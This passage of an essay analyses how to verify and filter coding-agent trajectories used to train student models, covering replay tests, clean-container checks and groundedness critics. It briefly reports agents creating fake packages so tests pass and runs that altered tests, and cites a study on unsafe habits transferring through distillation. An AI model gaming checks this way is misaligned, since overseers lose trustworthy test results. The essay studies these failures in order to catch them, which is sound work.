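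Many genuine transcripts would also fail a replay test. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, replayed 94 real coding runs in fresh containers without network access. After each step, they compared the output, exit code and changed files with the originals. They reproduced 70 of the runs (74%), using 26 rules to ignore differences in details such as times, temporary paths and memory addresses.

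Even then, they list only 28 of the 70 as exact matches. Another 32 matched once the output lines were sorted, and 10 had only the same characters in some order. A byte-for-byte standard would therefore have accepted at most 30% of the 94 runs.

Almost all the failures came from harmless differences in output, such as random tokens or items in a different order. Discarding every run that failed to replay would have removed about a quarter of these genuine runs.

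Looser matching can hide real errors. "1 passed, 0 failed" and "0 passed, 1 failed" contain the same characters in a different order, so a builder who compared only the characters and ignored their order would miss the difference. Shen and colleagues also compared exit codes, which would normally reveal it.

Another option is to compare the runs' final states. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) describes a pipeline that replays tasks that change data and requires each replay to reach the recorded final state. A model judge then checks that the observations, actions and final evidence are consistent. This approach tolerates a changed timestamp, but a false output partway through can go undetected if the run still ends in the right state.

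The choice of comparison can change the verdict considerably. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) studied agents that use simulated everyday apps. A strict comparison showed a gap of 26 cases, but comparing only the final database and test results left four confirmed discrepancies and one unmeasured case. The paper does not recommend the looser check, because it missed differences in state that mattered when the agent continued.

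Builders can remove some unpredictable tasks before generating any trajectories. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran each of SWE-Gym's 2,438 tasks three times to check for consistency and kept 2,272. Three runs will not reveal every unpredictable task, though. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) reports on 137 tests already known to give inconsistent results. On new hardware, only 62 of them were inconsistent, and 61 never varied in 100 runs.

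Network access causes similar trouble, because a web service may respond differently later. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes calling the tools again from replaying saved responses. Saved responses make a replay stable, but replaying them doesn't show whether they were true, since a false response will come back unchanged. A separate log of the original network traffic would be better evidence.

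Rerunning the recorded commands from trajectories made with real tools should cost much less than generating the trajectories, because it requires no calls to the agent's model. Simulated trajectories take more work to check because the builder must first set up the working installations that simulation was meant to avoid. Checking a random sample is a sensible compromise. If none of 300 randomly chosen transcripts contains a false output, the share of all transcripts that do is probably below about 1%, at 95% confidence.

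When a replay finds a false output, it is safer to keep only the part of the trajectory before the error. Correcting only the output would leave in place later steps that the agent based on the false version.

### Starting from a clean container

A setup can also appear to work because of something the transcript leaves out, such as a cached package or a temporary environment variable. *HerAgent* (2026) describes a setup agent that saves its steps as scripts, reruns them in a clean container, and accepts the setup only if the rerun also succeeds.

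A fake package saved with the agent's work will still be there in a clean container. Matter tested each repository in a fresh container but kept the files as the agent had left them, so the tests still passed using the fake packages. Matter could identify these passes as false only because the real packages were unobtainable. Rerunning saved scripts has the same weakness if one of them creates the fake package.

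For ordinary tasks, a builder can start with the original repository, install its declared dependencies only from their official sources, then apply the agent's patch and run the tests. If a required package is unavailable, the installation fails, and the builder can exclude the task.

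## Whether filtering for groundedness improves the trained agent

The argument for filtering assumes that students learn to make unsupported leaps by imitating those in their training data, that critics remove a good share of those leaps, and that students trained on the remaining data do better. P2T comes closest to testing all three assumptions together, but it compares only the students' scores and does not count their unsupported claims.

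### What students copy and what critics remove

Students pick up some working habits from their training data. *From Patches to Trajectories* reports that P2T's trajectories contained 31% fewer repeated file views than ordinary passing runs on the same tasks. A student trained on them made about 20% fewer repeated views on new problems. Li and colleagues ranked passing runs by how orderly they were. A student trained on the top-ranked runs averaged 51 steps per problem, compared with 63 for a student trained on the bottom-ranked ones.

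Other habits do not carry over from the training runs to the student. Li and colleagues also measured how much an agent changes its approach after an error, on a scale from 0 to 1. The top-ranked training runs averaged 0.83, but the student trained on them averaged 0.19, lower than a student trained on random runs, which averaged 0.27. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a 32-billion-parameter student trained on its runs. The student's successful runs shared 20.4% of the teacher's tool-use patterns and its failed runs shared 19.3%, so closer imitation was only weakly related to success.

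These results concern actions, whereas a groundedness critic mostly checks what the agent writes. The closest evidence about writing comes from mathematics. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026), a tutor model with a reference solution monitored another model's work. When the work stalled, the tutor cut it back to the last useful paragraph and inserted a hint in the other model's style. Hints made up less than 5% of the training text, but the student trained on it generated similar hints on its own in 30.5% of its proof attempts, while students trained without hints never did.

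The hints had this much influence partly because they were hard for the student to predict, so they accounted for a fifth to a quarter of the loss at the start of training. An unsupported leap is also hard to predict from the text before it. A few leaks may therefore affect a student more than one would expect from their number, although a hint to oneself differs from a false claim.

Critics remove only some of the unsupported leaps, since P2T checks at most a fifth of the steps it keeps and some judges miss most unsupported claims. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), making the filter stricter by adding a model judge did not reduce how often students picked up a teacher's unwanted habit, and the rate varied widely between training runs.

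### P2T's training experiment

The experiment uses about 1,800 SWE-Gym tasks that have a working installation and a developers' patch that passes the tests. Two teachers, Qwen3-Coder-480B and GLM-5, each produced a set of trajectories. Each set trained two students, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder.

The researchers compared P2T with two ways of using the same teachers' unguided runs, which covered 2,126 tasks. One keeps every run that passes the tests. The other also masks the steps that caused tool errors. Each student attempted each benchmark problem once, with these results on SWE-bench Verified:

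| Student and teacher | Test-pass filtering | With error masking | P2T, same number of trajectories | P2T, all trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, Qwen | 39.6% | 40.6% | 42.4% | 50.4% |
| 32B, GLM-5 | 38.4% | 38.8% | 39.2% | 49.0% |
| 14B, Qwen | 36.0% | 36.2% | 37.6% | 43.2% |
| 14B, GLM-5 | 34.8% | 35.4% | 36.6% | 42.8% |

The full P2T set outperformed test-pass filtering by 7.2 to 10.8 points. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 problems from the same collection, the gains were 7.0 to 8.0 points. The students' runs also became shorter, which lowered the cost of the 32B student with the Qwen teacher from $0.92 to $0.78 per problem.

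The paper labels the error-masking column "SWE-Lego", but masking is only one part of that system. Tao and colleagues trained their own students on about 18,100 trajectories. Their 8-billion-parameter student solved 42.2% of the problems, and their 32-billion-parameter student solved 52.6%. The larger student also started from a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, which solved 23.2% before training, compared with 6.2% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The table therefore shows that P2T's data did better than masking applied to these particular runs, but it doesn't show that P2T is better than SWE-Lego as a whole.

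### How much of the gain comes from better steps

P2T's guidance yields more trajectories than test-pass filtering. To control for size, the researchers randomly sampled as many P2T trajectories as there were in the test-pass set. Trained on this sample, the 32B student with the Qwen teacher scored 2.8 points higher than with test-pass filtering. Adding the remaining P2T trajectories raised the score by another 8.0 points. In the other three rows, the same-size sample gained only 0.8 to 1.8 points over test-pass filtering.

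In this control, the same-size sample accounts for at most about a quarter of the gain in any row. Most of the improvement came from having more trajectories, many of them on tasks that test-pass filtering had lost. Even the 2.8 points may not reflect better steps, because the random sample also includes some of those harder tasks. *From Patches to Trajectories* nevertheless concludes that the gain comes from the quality of each trajectory, "not data scale".

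A difference of 2.8 points is 14 problems out of 500, which could easily be due to chance. P2T scores higher in all eight same-size comparisons across the two benchmarks, so a small real gain is likely, although the comparisons are not independent because they share training data.

Another control gave ordinary sampling more computing time than P2T, whose data took about 226 GPU-hours to produce. The researchers used about 272 GPU-hours for four passes of unguided runs and kept the shortest successful run for each task. The 32B student trained on these runs scored 43.2%, compared with 50.4% for full P2T, so extra sampling did not replace the guidance.

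Training on short successful runs from four passes, with no check for groundedness, gave 43.2%, slightly above the 42.4% for the same-size P2T sample. The four passes covered somewhat more tasks than a single pass. Sampling several times and keeping short successes may therefore be enough to get the small part of P2T's gain that does not depend on extra data.

### Training without the gate

Without the groundedness gate, P2T can accept any edit that makes progress. The 32B student's score then falls from 50.4% to 43.2%, which happens to match the compute control. The 14B student's score falls from 43.2% to 35.0%, one point below its test-pass baseline, so it gets no benefit from the additional tasks. Replacing P2T's preference for short candidates with a random choice lowers the 32B student's score by only 1.6 points.

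This is the best available evidence that leaked knowledge harms a coding agent's training. An edit that leaks usually raises the progress score, so without the gate P2T would tend to choose such edits. The finished trajectories still have to pass the tests, and a leak makes that easier. The ungated data therefore probably covered at least as many tasks as the gated data, but the students learned less from it.

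The drops are also larger than chance variation on 500 problems would easily explain. If each student's results are independent, the 95% interval for the drop is roughly 1 to 13 points for the 32B student and 2 to 14 for the 14B student. These intervals do not include variation from retraining the same student.

The ablation removed the entity check and the judge together, so it does not show which one mattered. A text search alone might provide most of the benefit. The judge also rejects unexplained changes of direction, so some of the gain may come from excluding these even when they contained no unsupported statement.

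The gate also reduces the number of edits, which could help by itself because the teacher then writes more of the trajectory without guidance. A control that rejects the same share of edits at random would test this. If the student did equally well with random rejections, groundedness would not be the reason for the gain.

*From Patches to Trajectories* attributes the lower scores to the student making "the same unjustified leaps at test time", but the experiment did not measure how often either student made unsupported claims. The student trained without the gate might instead have learned to open files without first searching for the right one, as in the earlier example of a bug that could be in any of four files. It could then solve fewer problems without stating anything false.

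The gate checks only the curator's edits, so the result concerns leakage more than ordinary hallucination. If the teacher never receives privileged information, there are no such edits to check, and the ablation provides little reason to expect a seven-point gain from filtering the teacher's own guesses.

### Filters for ordinary agent runs

Newer studies of ordinary runs find smaller gains, and their filters combine many criteria. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCurate*, selected 1,000 runs at a time from two collections, 4,286 runs that they made with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 17,220 from Nvidia's Nemotron data. They used each selection to train a 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen 3.5 9B, and tested it on SWE-bench Verified:

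| Selection method | DeepSeek runs | Nemotron runs |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.9% | 53.9% |
| Random choice | 61.7% | 52.9% |
| Passing runs only | 61.9% | 54.4% |
| Hand-written rules | 63.1% | 54.4% |
| Model judge | 62.9% | 54.8% |
| MetaCurate | 64.0% | 56.5% |

MetaCurate has a model revise a set of rules and scoring criteria until their rankings agree with a judge that compares runs in pairs. MetaCurate did best on both collections, but the rules, the judge and test-pass filtering all came within two points of random choice. Scores varied by up to about two points across repeated tests of the same trained model, so many of these differences are uncertain.

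The gains over random selection are about as large as those from P2T's same-size sample, which suggests that better selection adds a few points for the same amount of data. Stronger students may gain less. A 27-billion-parameter model already solved 72.3% before this training, and rose to 72.7% with randomly chosen runs and 74.3% with MetaCurate's selection.

Li and colleagues found that the choice of passing runs made a larger difference. With 1,024 runs in each training set, their student model scored 27.6% when trained on the top-ranked runs, 24.8% on random ones and 21.8% on the bottom-ranked ones. The model scored 24.4% without this training, so training on the bottom-ranked runs seems to have made it worse. When a GPT-4o judge selected the runs, the student scored 28.4%.

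One part of Li and colleagues' score uses a word list to check whether an agent does the kind of action it has just announced, such as reading or editing a file. When they left this part out of the ranking, the student's score fell to 23.0%, though each score comes from a single training run. This result concerns consistency between words and actions, not groundedness, because an agent can invent the cause of a bug, announce that it will read a file, and get full marks for reading it.

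Xu and colleagues' GEM pipeline comes closer to testing a groundedness filter on ordinary data. Both of its student models scored lower without the model check, though the larger one's score fell less. This is consistent with a modest benefit that shrinks for larger models, but two students are too few to establish a trend.

### Useful data that a strict filter can discard

Filtering helps only if the gain in data quality outweighs the loss of examples. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares 16 ways of choosing data for a code agent, with training sets of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 trajectories. It concludes that quantity mattered more than quality, but its quality scores measure efficiency and style, not groundedness.

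Tao and colleagues' 8B student scored 40.4% when trained on all 14,600 passing runs. Removing about 500 poor ones, including runs that had altered the tests, raised the score to 41.0%. Adding 4,000 runs that found the right files but failed to fix the bug raised it to 42.2%, twice the gain from filtering.

A groundedness critic could help choose such runs, because its verdict does not depend on whether the final patch works. When Kim and colleagues' judge compared a failed run with a successful one, it preferred the failed run 28.3% of the time.

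Builders can also limit the damage from overly strict rules. In *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), rules discard trajectories with clear violations and flag ambiguous ones for a model judge, which keeps those in which the apparent violation is harmless. If the judge is reliable, this should recover some grounded trajectories that the rules alone would reject, such as one that names a file the agent is about to create.

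Two mathematics studies show how a student model can benefit from examples that a strict critic would reject. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted reasoning models to write less. They asked a model that does not produce long reasoning to solve each problem, giving it more and more of another model's reasoning until it succeeded.

If the model needed no help, the training example contained only a short phrase such as "Direct answer", followed by the answer. About 36% of the examples were like this. If the model needed the first part of the reasoning, the example kept only that part. If the model failed even with all the reasoning, the example kept all of it.

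A critic that required written support for every answer would reject the direct-answer examples. Yet three of the four trained models used 27% to 35% fewer tokens on average across five mathematics benchmarks, while their accuracy stayed within a point of its previous level. The smallest model lost 2.9 points. The comparison with coding agents is limited because a model may be able to do a calculation without writing down the steps, but it cannot know what a file contains without reading it.

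In the hint-splicing study, different filters changed different abilities. Mahdavi and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter student on several versions of their data and tested it on AIME problems and 1,440 attempts at olympiad proofs. They scored each proof from 0 to 7:

| Training data | Examples | AIME accuracy | Mean proof score | Proofs scoring at least 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning without a tutor | 2,500 | 60.6% | 0.97 | 20 |
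| All accepted examples with a tutor | 2,130 | 61.5% | 1.21 | 25 |
| Defective examples removed | 2,009 | 64.4% | 1.15 | 41 |
| Over-hinted examples also removed | 1,790 | 64.2% | 1.14 | 45 |

The defects included private reasoning that had leaked into the written solution and damage from automatic shortening. Removing the defective examples increased the number of excellent proofs but slightly lowered the mean score. In the over-hinted examples, even the strongest hints had not led to progress. Removing these hardly changed the scores, but the number of attempts that finished without getting stuck in repetition or being cut off rose from 820 to 927.

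The proof test contains only 45 problems, so the small differences are uncertain. Still, the study shows why one score may not capture what a filter changes. A groundedness filter could make an agent's reports more accurate without increasing the number of bugs it fixes. The score can also rise without the agent getting better at fixing bugs. Tao and colleagues' 32B student solved 57.6% of SWE-bench Verified when the repositories' version history could contain the official fixes, and 52.6% when it could not.

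### A more direct experiment

A direct test would start with unguided runs that pass the tests and have a critic mark every unsupported sentence. One student would train on all the text, a second with the marked sentences masked from the loss, and a third, the control, with the same amount of randomly chosen text masked. All three would see the same tasks and context, so comparing the second and third would show whether the critic had chosen the right sentences. Two more students, one trained with only the entity check choosing what to mask and one with only the judge, would show how much each half of the critic contributes.

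The researchers would then count unsupported claims in the students' own runs on new problems, with human labels or a judge not used in the filtering. They would also record how many problems each student solved.

If the students solve about half the problems, each needs around 4,800 attempts to reduce the margin of error on the difference in their solve rates to two points. That is nearly ten attempts at every problem in SWE-bench Verified, not counting repeated training runs. Measuring groundedness directly would take less work. If filtering cut the share of unsupported claims from 20% to 15%, about 440 independent claims from each student would reduce the margin of error to five points, the size of that difference.
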